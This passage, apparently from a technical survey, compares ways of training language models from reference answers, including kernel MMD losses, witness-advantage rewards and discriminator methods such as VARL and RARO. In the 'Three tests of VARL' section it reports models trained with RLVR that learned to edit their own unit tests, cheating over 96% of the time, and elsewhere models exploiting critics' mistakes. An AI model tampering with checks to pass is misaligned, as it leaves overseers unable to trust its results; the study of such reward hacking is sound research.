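RLVR therefore does not have to reduce sample diversity as much as it did in the EBFT experiments. The best EBFT runs also had the advantage of a cross-entropy term on the reference solutions, which RLVR lacked. Adding this term to RLVR would be easy on the coding data, where every task has a reference solution. It would show how much of the difference in fit comes from feature matching itself.

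## Kernel methods that match more than the mean

Feature matching compares averages, so it misses any error that leaves the averages unchanged. In the earlier sorting example, the faulty model pairs each sort order with the wrong end of the list, so all its programs return the smallest number. Its average features still match those of the references. Kernel methods can detect this kind of error.

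### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel to compare a model with the references:

MMD² = S(model, model) + S(references, references) − 2 S(model, references),

where S is the average similarity of two independent draws, one from each of the distributions in brackets.

The linear kernel is the dot product, k(a, b) = a·b. If m and μ are the mean features of the model and the references, the three averages with this kernel are m·m, μ·μ and m·μ, and the total is ‖m − μ‖². The feature-matching loss is therefore squared MMD with a linear kernel, averaged over contexts.

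The Gaussian kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2015) explains that the kernel's series expansion contains products of features of every order. The MMD with this kernel therefore compares variances, correlations and all higher moments as well as means, and is zero only when the two distributions of feature vectors are identical.

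In the sorting example, each program can be represented by a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the program sorts in ascending order, the second is 1 if it takes the last item, and each is otherwise 0. The references are then at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the faulty model's programs are at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Kernel | S(model, model) | S(references, references) | S(model, references) | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
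| Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.99502 | 0.99502 | 0.99501 | 0.00002 |

Matching the variance of each feature would not help, because every feature has a variance of 0.25 under both distributions. The Gaussian kernel detects the fault because it responds to the combination of features.

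The last two rows show why the bandwidth matters. With σ = 0.1, any two different programs have a similarity of almost zero, so a nearly correct program is scored almost the same as nonsense. With σ = 10, the kernel is almost linear. An error that shifted the mean by 1 would produce a loss of about 0.01, which is 400 times the loss from the wrong combination.

A Gaussian kernel would also strengthen the theory behind EBFT, because it requires only that different completions have different features, not that the features be rich enough for equal means to imply equal distributions. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* cites a recent result that the last-token activations of left-to-right transformers almost surely meet this weaker requirement. If EBFT's features also meet it, a Gaussian version of its loss would be strictly proper. However, that guarantee applies to exact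 averages, and four samples may be too few to reveal a subtle difference.

### Moment matching before large language models

Li and colleagues used MMD to train image generators, as did *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015). Both offered it as an alternative to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. MMD replaces that second network with a fixed formula. Since an image is a list of continuous numbers, the gradient can pass through it to the generator.

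The choice of features mattered even then. Li and colleagues first compared raw pixels, using batches of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. On handwritten digits, this gave a test log-likelihood of 147, compared with 225 for a GAN. When they instead matched the internal codes of a frozen autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, the score rose to 282. They summed several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths σ to avoid relying on a single one.

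The approach did not match GANs on harder images. *MMD GAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reported that the earlier approach performed worse than GANs on large datasets and needed large batches, and proposed learning the kernel adversarially to address these problems.

Padhi, Dognin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching*, applied feature matching with frozen pretrained features to text. Their generator turned random noise into a sentence, and the loss compared the mean and variance of each feature at each word position with those of real sentences. They avoided policy gradients by giving the feature network a differentiable mixture of word embeddings at each position, weighted by the generator's word probabilities, instead of sampled words.

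With features from BERT, a pretrained language model, this method reached a BLEU-4 score of 0.277 on image captions. It scored 0.077 with word vectors from GloVe, an older method that ignores context, and the best of five GANs scored 0.026. The GANs were a weak baseline because they had no pretraining, which they usually need. The generated captions were also too similar to each other. Their Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between a model's own outputs, was 0.802, compared with 0.487 for real captions.

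### Training diffusion language models with MMD

Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill in many positions at each step, so taking fewer steps makes them faster. But a masked model samples all the tokens in a step independently. If it chooses the sort order and the item to take in the same step, each with the correct 50:50 probabilities, half its programs will be wrong because the two choices don't match. Cross-entropy is computed on each token separately, so it doesn't penalize these mismatches.

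*Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, published in October 2026, fine-tunes these models with a Gaussian kernel. For a masked model, one training step works as follows:

1. Mask part of a reference text and run the model once to get probabilities for the missing tokens.
2. Draw several small sets of completions from those probabilities, typically four sets of two.
3. Pass the reference and the completions through a frozen diffusion model, and keep one feature vector for each filled-in token.
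4. Define the similarity of two texts as the average Gaussian similarity over all pairs of these tokens, one from each text.
5. Score each set by twice its average similarity to the reference, minus the average similarity between its own members.
6. Subtract the average score of the other sets, and use the result as the policy-gradient weight for every completion in the set.

The usual leave-one-out baseline is valid here because the sets are independent. EBFT scores samples individually within one group, so it needs its corrected baseline. Both schemes follow the gradient of their loss on average, but scoring whole sets is noisier because each completion also receives credit or blame for its partner. The extra noise is acceptable for diffusion models because a single pass generates all the completions. Going from one set to two makes the baseline possible and brought the largest improvement,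 while further sets added little.

Keeping a vector for every token yields many observations from each text, which is useful when there is only one reference. However, the loss pools all positions together, so if a feature depended only on the token itself, a model that wrote AB and BA would match the references AA and BB. Features from inside a network reduce this problem because each one also reflects the surrounding text, and they worked better than plain token embeddings. The researchers still do not claim that matching these features guarantees matching distributions.

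### Which parts of the loss matter

The experiment most relevant to EBFT compares five losses on GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems:

- a Gaussian kernel on the features of individual tokens;
- a Gaussian kernel on one averaged vector per text;
- a linear kernel, which matches only the mean features;
- attraction alone, which rewards similarity to the reference and ignores similarity between samples;
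- feature regression, which pushes each sample's features towards the reference's, position by position.

The token-level Gaussian kernel gave the best accuracy for a given number of steps. Its advantage was larger for masked models than for models that generate continuous vectors and then decode them into tokens. Attraction alone and feature regression each lowered accuracy, especially for the continuous models. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact scores.

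With masked models on web text, the first three losses ranked in the order listed, and the other two were far behind. Continuous models collapsed when trained with attraction or regression. These results support a diversity term more clearly than EBFT's own experiments do, because the drop in accuracy in EBFT came from removing the diversity and cross-entropy terms together.

The linear baseline in this comparison is simpler than EBFT because it uses one layer of the network and no whitening. The result therefore shows that plain mean matching can be improved, but it doesn't establish how much a Gaussian kernel would add to EBFT.

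MMD helped most when the continuous models used few steps. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 13.8% to 27.5% with eight steps, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% with 64. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting errors caused by fast parallel generation.

The web-text results need more caution because they rely on generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another model, and on the variety of words within each text. On these measures, the method beat a related one in *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Oba, Furuta and Okazaki, 2026) that pulls generated features towards nearby reference features and pushes them away from nearby samples. With eight steps, its perplexity was 43.5, compared with 55.0 for the drifting method.

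But *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that both measures can look excellent even when a model has collapsed completely. When 512 real texts were replaced with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage, perplexity improved from 15.1 to 6.4 and the word-variety score rose from 5.44 to 5.74. The paper proposes using a kernel distance to compare whole collections of texts instead. Without such a test, we cannot tell from the web-text scores whether the penalty for similar samples keeps the outputs varied.

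### Results at 16 billion parameters

The researchers also fine-tuned two existing 16-billion-parameter diffusion models, one for maths and one for code. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens generated per model pass.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per pass before | Tokens per pass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Instruct | 83.5 | 85.9 | 7.36 | 8.07 |
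| MBPP-Instruct | 79.2 | 83.0 | 5.86 | 6.10 |
| GSM8K | 92.1 | 92.1 | 5.48 | 6.15 |
| MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 5.94 | 6.84 |

Training took 400 steps, or about 2.5 GPU-hours for the code model, compared with at least 36 GPU-hours for an epoch of EBFT on a much smaller model. The reference answers came from an earlier diffusion model, LLaDA-2.0-mini, which scored 84.2 and 80.6 on the two coding benchmarks. The trained code model scores higher on both and generates about twice as many tokens per pass.

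The speed gains are consistent across benchmarks. The accuracy gains are less certain, since a 2.4-point gain on HumanEval is only four problems. The comparison also lacks a run with 400 more steps of the original training loss, so it does not separate the effect of MMD from the effect of further training.

### Using a Gaussian kernel in a left-to-right model

Nothing in MMD is specific to diffusion models. EBFT's unwhitened reward uses features only through dot products, so one could replace each of them with a Gaussian similarity:

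r_j = 2k(ŷ_j, y) − (2/(n−1)) Σ k(ŷ_j, ŷ_j'), summed over all j' other than j.

The corrected baseline would work the same way and add negligible computation. No one appears to have published a test of this on free-form text.

However, EBFT's whitening would cancel the kernel's benefit. With four distinct samples, whitening makes their feature vectors perpendicular and equal in length, so every pair is equally far apart. A Gaussian kernel would then assign the same similarity to every pair, just as the dot product does. Benefiting from the kernel would require either dropping whitening, which made EBFT perform noticeably worse, or estimating the whitening matrix from many more samples.

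The gains from token-level features may not carry over to left-to-right models either. In a diffusion model, each token's features can reflect the text on both sides, whereas in a left-to-right model they reflect only the text up to that token. In tests on masked diffusion models, features from a left-to-right network were less effective than diffusion features. A left-to-right model also chooses each token based on the previous ones, so a loss that corrects for independent choices is less useful. Generating large groups of samples also takes a lot of compute, because each new token requires a separate pass.

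*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test. It trains a left-to-right model that predicts continuous vectors instead of tokens, so it can avoid policy gradients. Its loss, based on a measure known as the energy score, uses distances in place of similarities:

2 × average ‖x − y‖^α − average ‖x − x′‖^α,

where x and x′ are independent samples and y is the reference. The score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. At exactly α = 2, the variance of the samples cancels and the formula becomes 2‖m − y‖², which is mean matching again. The stronger guarantee therefore does not require a Gaussian kernel, but the model's continuous outputs leave open how well such a loss would work with sampled tokens.

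### The witness advantage

Left-to-right models can already learn from an MMD reward when there are only a few possible outcomes. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) give a model the probabilities of several outcomes and ask it to draw one. Instruction-tuned models often describe the distribution correctly but then fail to sample from it. When told that a coin had a 0.005 chance of heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678.

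They use an exact-match kernel, which is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise. Squared MMD is then the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, as in the one-token example with one-hot features. The witness function of MMD shows where two distributions differ, and here it is proportional to the model's excess probability for each outcome. Reversing its sign gives a reward for sample i with outcome xᵢ:

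Aᵢ = 2 × (target probability of xᵢ − share of the other samples with outcome xᵢ).

This is EBFT's unwhitened reward for one-hot features, with the known target probabilities in place of a single reference.

GRPO can't train the model if every sample's reward is the same score for how well the whole group matches the target. Each reward then equals the group mean, which leaves the model unchanged.

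Arabi and colleagues tried to make the group score work by dividing 256 samples into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. On most training targets, the median error was the same after training as before. Because 64 samples share each score, the signal gives very little information about which outcomes should become more common. It is also biased, because even a perfect model's 64 draws will not match the target exactly. The diffusion method also shares scores, but among only two or four completions, and its estimate of MMD is unbiased.

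### Why subtracting the group mean favours common outcomes

The witness advantage gives different samples different rewards, so subtracting the group mean does not cancel them, but it leaves a small bias. Arabi and colleagues give an example with six samples: three of outcome a, one each of b and c, and one invalid answer. The last column below shows the rewards minus their mean, 0.27.

| Outcome | Target probability | Share of the other samples | Witness advantage | After subtracting the mean |
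|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (three samples) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The bias arises because each sample affects the rewards of the others. Suppose the group has G samples and the model gives outcome x a probability π(x). When sample i has outcome x, on average (G − 1)π(x) of the other samples match it. Sample i lowers the reward of each match by 2/(G − 1), which lowers the group mean by 2π(x)/G. Subtracting this lower mean gives sample i a higher net reward. This increase is larger for common outcomes, so it concentrates the model's probability on outcomes that are already common.

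With 64 samples the bias is tiny, and training in the one-token example would settle at probabilities of 0.604, 0.299 and 0.096 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Arabi and colleagues prove that the total error from this bias is at most 1/(G − 2) for G samples, or 0.016 for 64. The bias matters more in small groups. With two samples, the model would do best by always giving the most likely outcome. EBFT's corrected baseline removes the same bias.

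### What the witness advantage achieved

Training took about one GPU-hour and lowered the biased coin's chance of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the stated 0.005.

A broader test used 100 targets from five families of distributions that the model had not seen in training. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target frequencies, minus the error a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests instruction following.

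| Model | Median error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

Cross-entropy did better on the training targets and on new parameters for familiar distributions, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. EBFT's advantage over SFT also seems to come partly from changing the base model less. The witness runs included a small KL penalty, which would help keep the model close to the base model. In a separate experiment on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, the witness advantage removed 80% to 92% of the error on test prompts but lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

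Squared distance may not be the best measure even when the outcomes are known. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to solve maths and programming problems while spreading its answers over five languages in set proportions. They compared the squared-distance reward with rewards derived from KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. When the target excluded two languages and divided the answers evenly among the other three, models trained with the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards matched it more closely than those trained with squared distance.

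One likely reason is that the squared-distance penalty shrinks as an unwanted outcome becomes rare. If an excluded language has a probability of 0.02, its squared-distance reward is −0.02. For the KL divergence that cross-entropy minimises, the reward is the target probability divided by the model's probability, minus 1. An excluded language has a target probability of 0, so this reward stays at −1 however rare the language becomes. Exact whitening with one-hot features would give twice this reward. The result is therefore some evidence for EBFT's original reason for whitening, but not for the four-sample version it uses.

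## Trained discriminators and other rewards taken from references

One can train a second network, a discriminator, to tell reference text from the model's samples, instead of choosing features in advance. The discriminator's score is the reward, so a sample gets a higher reward if the discriminator classifies it as reference text. The two networks train together, so the discriminator can learn new differences as the model removes old ones.

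Feature matching is a restricted case of rewarding samples with a discriminator's score. Suppose the discriminator can only score a completion by a weighted sum of its frozen features, w·φ, with a weight vector of length 1. The references' average score exceeds the samples' by w·(μ − m). This gap is largest when w points along μ − m, where it equals the square root of the feature-matching loss. For a given context, EBFT's expected reward, 2φ(ŷ)·(μ − m), is this best discriminator's score times a constant. EBFT can compute this discriminator from a formula, so it does not have to train one.

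A trained network can learn more than weighted sums. In the sorting example, where matching the means fails, a small network could learn which combinations of sort order and list end are wrong. But the reward changes during training, and the language model may learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### How text GANs fell behind likelihood training

*Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2017) combined a discriminator with moment matching in TextGAN. The discriminator turned each sentence into 900 features. It was trained to classify sentences as real or generated and to maximize the MMD between the two groups' features, while the generator was trained to minimize it. Zhang and colleagues argued that adaptive features keep training focused on whatever the generator currently does worst, which a frozen autoencoder's features cannot do.

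Their generator never learned to fool the discriminator, which after training still gave generated sentences only about a 5% probability of being real. They expected moment matching to keep the output varied, but a comparison on news text in *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) suggests otherwise. TextGAN's Self-BLEU for sequences of up to five words was 0.96, compared with 0.24 for real news, so its sentences were nearly all alike. Caccia and colleagues found that most official GAN code was prone to this kind of collapse, so the implementation may be partly responsible.

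They also showed that early papers had overrated text GANs by measuring quality alone. Lowering the sampling temperature of a likelihood-trained model improves its sentences but makes them less varied. At a temperature of 0.8, such a model beat LeakGAN, the strongest of five published GANs, on both quality (BLEU of 0.32 against 0.27) and variety (Self-BLEU of 0.41 against 0.51, where lower means more varied). Their own GAN also lost, although they ran 300 tuning trials for it and only 50 for the likelihood model. The GAN's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

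*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) considerably narrowed the gap between GANs and likelihood-trained models. The GAN scored slightly better on one measure, but the likelihood model's samples appeared more varied on another.

### Multiplying correctness by a discriminator's score

Recent adversarial methods start from pretrained language models, whose samples are already fluent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a checker as well. Their method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), uses the reward

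r(ŷ) = correct(ŷ) × D(φ(ŷ), c),

where correct(ŷ) is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference. Here φ is a feature map that the developer chooses for the task. It can be as simple as deleting the model's reasoning and keeping the final answer. One training step works as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to each of 128 prompts and check them.
2. Give each wrong answer a reward of 0 and each correct answer the discriminator's score.
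3. Update the model with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of references and correct samples.

Leaving out wrong samples stops the discriminator from spending its capacity on errors that the checker already catches.

An ideal discriminator would output the reference probability divided by the sum of the reference and model probabilities. In the one-token example, if all three tokens count as correct, this gives A a score of 0.43 and B and C scores of 0.67 each, so training lowers A. Once the model matches the references, every correct answer scores 0.5. The optimum is therefore a model that is always correct and whose answers have the same distribution of features as the references. (The paper links this reward to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Because each update holds the discriminator fixed, training actually follows the gradient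 of another divergence, the KL from the references to an even mixture of references and model. Both are smallest at the same point.)

The score must stay positive for the multiplication to work. If the reward used the discriminator's log-odds, a correct answer with a score below 0.5 would earn a negative reward, which is worse than the 0 a wrong answer earns. Multiplying EBFT's reward by correctness would cause the same problem, since token A's expected reward in the example is −0.4. A developer could add the two rewards instead, but would have to choose a weight. Unit tests also can't be run on eight-token rollouts because they need whole programs.

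### Three tests of VARL

| | Bug fixing | Stories | Flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT |
| References | 22,000 human fixes | 25,000 human stories from Reddit | 15,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Checker | Unit tests | A language model prefers the sample to the human story | Tests in a file that the model can edit |
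| Discriminator's input | Final code, with the problem and the buggy program | A summary of the story | Final files |
| Result with VARL | Accuracy from 50% to 65% | Win rate from 2% to 22% | True accuracy from 20% to 60% |

Damani and colleagues compared VARL with SFT, with RLVR using the same checker, and with a version that used only the discriminator's score.

In bug fixing, VARL and RLVR reached similar accuracy, but RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program even though the prompt asked it not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. SFT and the discriminator-only model also made small edits, but neither became more accurate. In one published example, the buggy program uses the wrong operator for powers and loses its list while sorting it. SFT corrects only the operator, RLVR rewrites everything and still gets it wrong, and VARL fixes both faults without changing the rest.

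For stories, the checker is a judge model's preference, not a true verifier. The final win rates come from a different judge, GPT-5.5, which still preferred the human story 78% of the time. RLVR won slightly more often than VARL, but its stories were clearly less varied. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories per method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. By these labels, VARL's stories were more varied than RLVR's and closer to the human distribution. This measure favours VARL somewhat, because the summaries given to its discriminator also describe tone, plot structure and originality.

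In the third task, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic and return its solution along with the unchanged test file. With RLVR, the model learned to edit the tests. Even when training started from SFT and included a KL penalty, the rate of cheating stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy nearly equalled that of a model trained with tests it could not edit. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked much worse here, because a cheating answer still received its full point from the checker.

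The 1% cheating rate is lower than VARL's objective favours. About 10% of the o4-mini references cheat, so a model that matched them would cheat equally often. At a rate of 1%, an ideal discriminator would score cheating answers at 0.91 and honest ones at 0.48, which would push the rate back up. The rate may have stayed low because cheating became too rare for the model to sample, or because the model cheats differently from o4-mini. The objective does not guarantee the low rate, and a longer run might not preserve it. Damani and colleagues say that VARL will not always prevent such behaviour.

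### A critic that compares the sample with the reference

VARL's discriminator judges an answer without seeing the reference for the same prompt. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, in which the discriminator sees both. This discriminator, called the critic, is a language model that reasons in writing about a reference answer and a sampled one, then says which is the reference or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The model that generates the sampled answer receives 1 if the critic picks that answer as the reference and 0.6 for a tie. A single network serves as both the critic and the answering model, and the method uses no verifier.

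The table gives accuracy on Countdown, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, and on DeepMath, a broad set of maths problems. The last column is the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood of the reference | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
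| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO comes close to RLVR on Countdown and closes more than half of the gap on DeepMath. Part of its lead over SFT comes from reasoning before answering, which SFT on bare answers does not train.

### Why the discriminator alone did not improve bug fixing

EBFT and RARO both raised accuracy without a verifier, but VARL's discriminator-only version failed. The most important difference is probably access to the reference. EBFT compares each sample with the reference for the same context, and RARO's critic can compare two final answers. VARL's discriminator has to judge from the code alone whether a fix works, and a wrong fix can look just as human-written as a right one.

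RARO's ablation only partly supports this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 29.6% on DeepMath, a critic without the reference raised accuracy to 36.9%, while the full method reached 41.3%. But that critic wrote out its reasoning before judging, so it could check some of the mathematics itself, whereas VARL's discriminator gives a score directly.

The starting models also differed. EBFT began with a small base model that often seems to have failed because of formatting, which imitation can fix. VARL's bug-fixing model was larger and already instruction-tuned. SFT on the human fixes did not make it more accurate either, so there may be little it can learn about correctness from these references.

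Rollout length may matter too. The discriminator gives one score to a whole program, and a single wrong character barely changes how human the program looks. EBFT scores eight tokens at a time, so the same character can change a large part of what it compares. However, most eight-token windows in a bug fix contain code that the fix leaves unchanged, so EBFT might also learn little from this task. Damani and colleagues did not run EBFT. Running it on their data, or giving their discriminator the human fix, would help separate these explanations.

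### Fixed and trained features

Damani and colleagues criticise EBFT for matching a fixed set of statistics, and the sorting example shows that the concern is valid. A trained discriminator can find differences that nobody anticipated, including ones that don't matter. VARL therefore restricts its discriminator too, giving it summaries instead of whole stories. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length. The model's stories then swung between long and short, and its reward from the judge was lower.

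Trained rewards are also easier to exploit. RARO stores past samples and uses them for half of the critic's training. Without this store, the model cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's reward began to oscillate after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output only ties. The small model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without the store and 41.3% with it. Even with the store, the rewards oscillated during training on poems.

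VARL needs similar precautions. It keeps both recent and older samples, trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, and pauses the discriminator's updates whenever its accuracy reaches 80%. Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

The plain feature-matching loss is more stable because its target is fixed. A model cannot lower the loss by drifting away from the references, and developers can compare the loss across a whole run. Jelassi and colleagues also contrast RARO, which reduces its comparison to a single learned score, with EBFT, which matches a vector of features. This overstates the difference, since each EBFT sample also receives a single number as its reward.

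Jelassi and colleagues suggest adaptive feature networks as future work. An easier first step would be to train a discriminator on a finished EBFT model's samples, without using it as a reward. If it could easily distinguish new samples from references, the samples it classified correctly would show what the frozen features miss.

### Written checks and likelihood rewards

A reference can also supply a checklist, as in RLVRR, the method introduced in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A language model extracts key points from each reference and a few keywords for each point, and writes short Python checks for properties such as length and formatting. During training, one half of the reward measures how many keywords appear in the right order, using the best match among three references for each point. The other half is the weighted result of the Python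 checks.

On five tests of open-ended instruction following, RLVRR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 11.6 to 39.8, using 10,000 prompts. SFT scored 36.3 when trained on the same prompts and 38.5 with ten times as many. GRPO scored 37.3 with a learned reward model and 31.6 with BLEU as the reward. RLVRR's checks take little compute, but they cover only what someone can specify. A list of the right keywords in the right order and format could receive the full reward without making sense, though a KL penalty makes it less likely that the model will learn to write such lists.

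The reward can also be the probability that the model itself gives to the reference answer after writing some reasoning. This needs no second network, but it works only if the model's reasoning already makes the reference noticeably more or less likely. Cai and colleagues found that it beat SFT on DeepMath but achieved almost nothing on Countdown, where the starting model solved only 2% of the problems. A similar reward, RLPR, scored 36.7 in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, barely above SFT on the same prompts.

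One of the two versions that Cai and colleagues tried has an additional problem with long answers. It multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer by 0.1 and raises any result below −1 to −1. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning when the reference's log-probability stays below −10, as it would for almost every poem.

### Which mix of answers each reward favours

The table uses the earlier example, in which 60% of references are A, 30% are B and 10% are C. It assumes that all three are acceptable and that any discriminator or critic is ideal.

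| Reward | Best probabilities for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| VARL | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| RARO, with 0.55 for a tie | Any mix near the references, such as 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 |
| RLVRR, with checks that all three pass | Any mix |
| Log-probability of the reference | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Probability of the reference | 1, 0, 0 |
| Similarity to the reference alone (EBFT with α = 0) | 1, 0, 0 |

RARO tolerates small deviations because the critic gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie unless its chance of choosing correctly is above 55%. With the mix in the table, that chance is never above 55%, so the model always gets a reward of 0.6, the most it can get from an ideal critic. For poems, the critic's reward for a tie is only 0.5, which removes this tolerance.

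RLVRR behaves like ordinary RLVR, with no preference among answers that pass every check.

Whether a likelihood reward favors matching the mix or always answering A depends on the logarithm. Without it, the reward is the probability of the reference, which averages 0.46 for a model that matches the mix and 0.6 for one that always answers A. With the logarithm, always answering A scores worse, because the reference is sometimes B or C. The other version that Cai and colleagues tried uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so its optimum depends on answer length. The best mix is about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 if all answers have two tokens, but already 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09 if they have 20.

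Even the log-probability reward discourages a model that reasons first from settling on one answer. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, matching the references, and leaves it almost certain of its answer each time. The reward is then very low whenever the reasoning leads to a different answer from the reference. The reward would be highest if, after every piece of reasoning, the model still gave A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. An ideal discriminator avoids this problem because it scores only the answers, regardless of how certain the model was when it wrote them.
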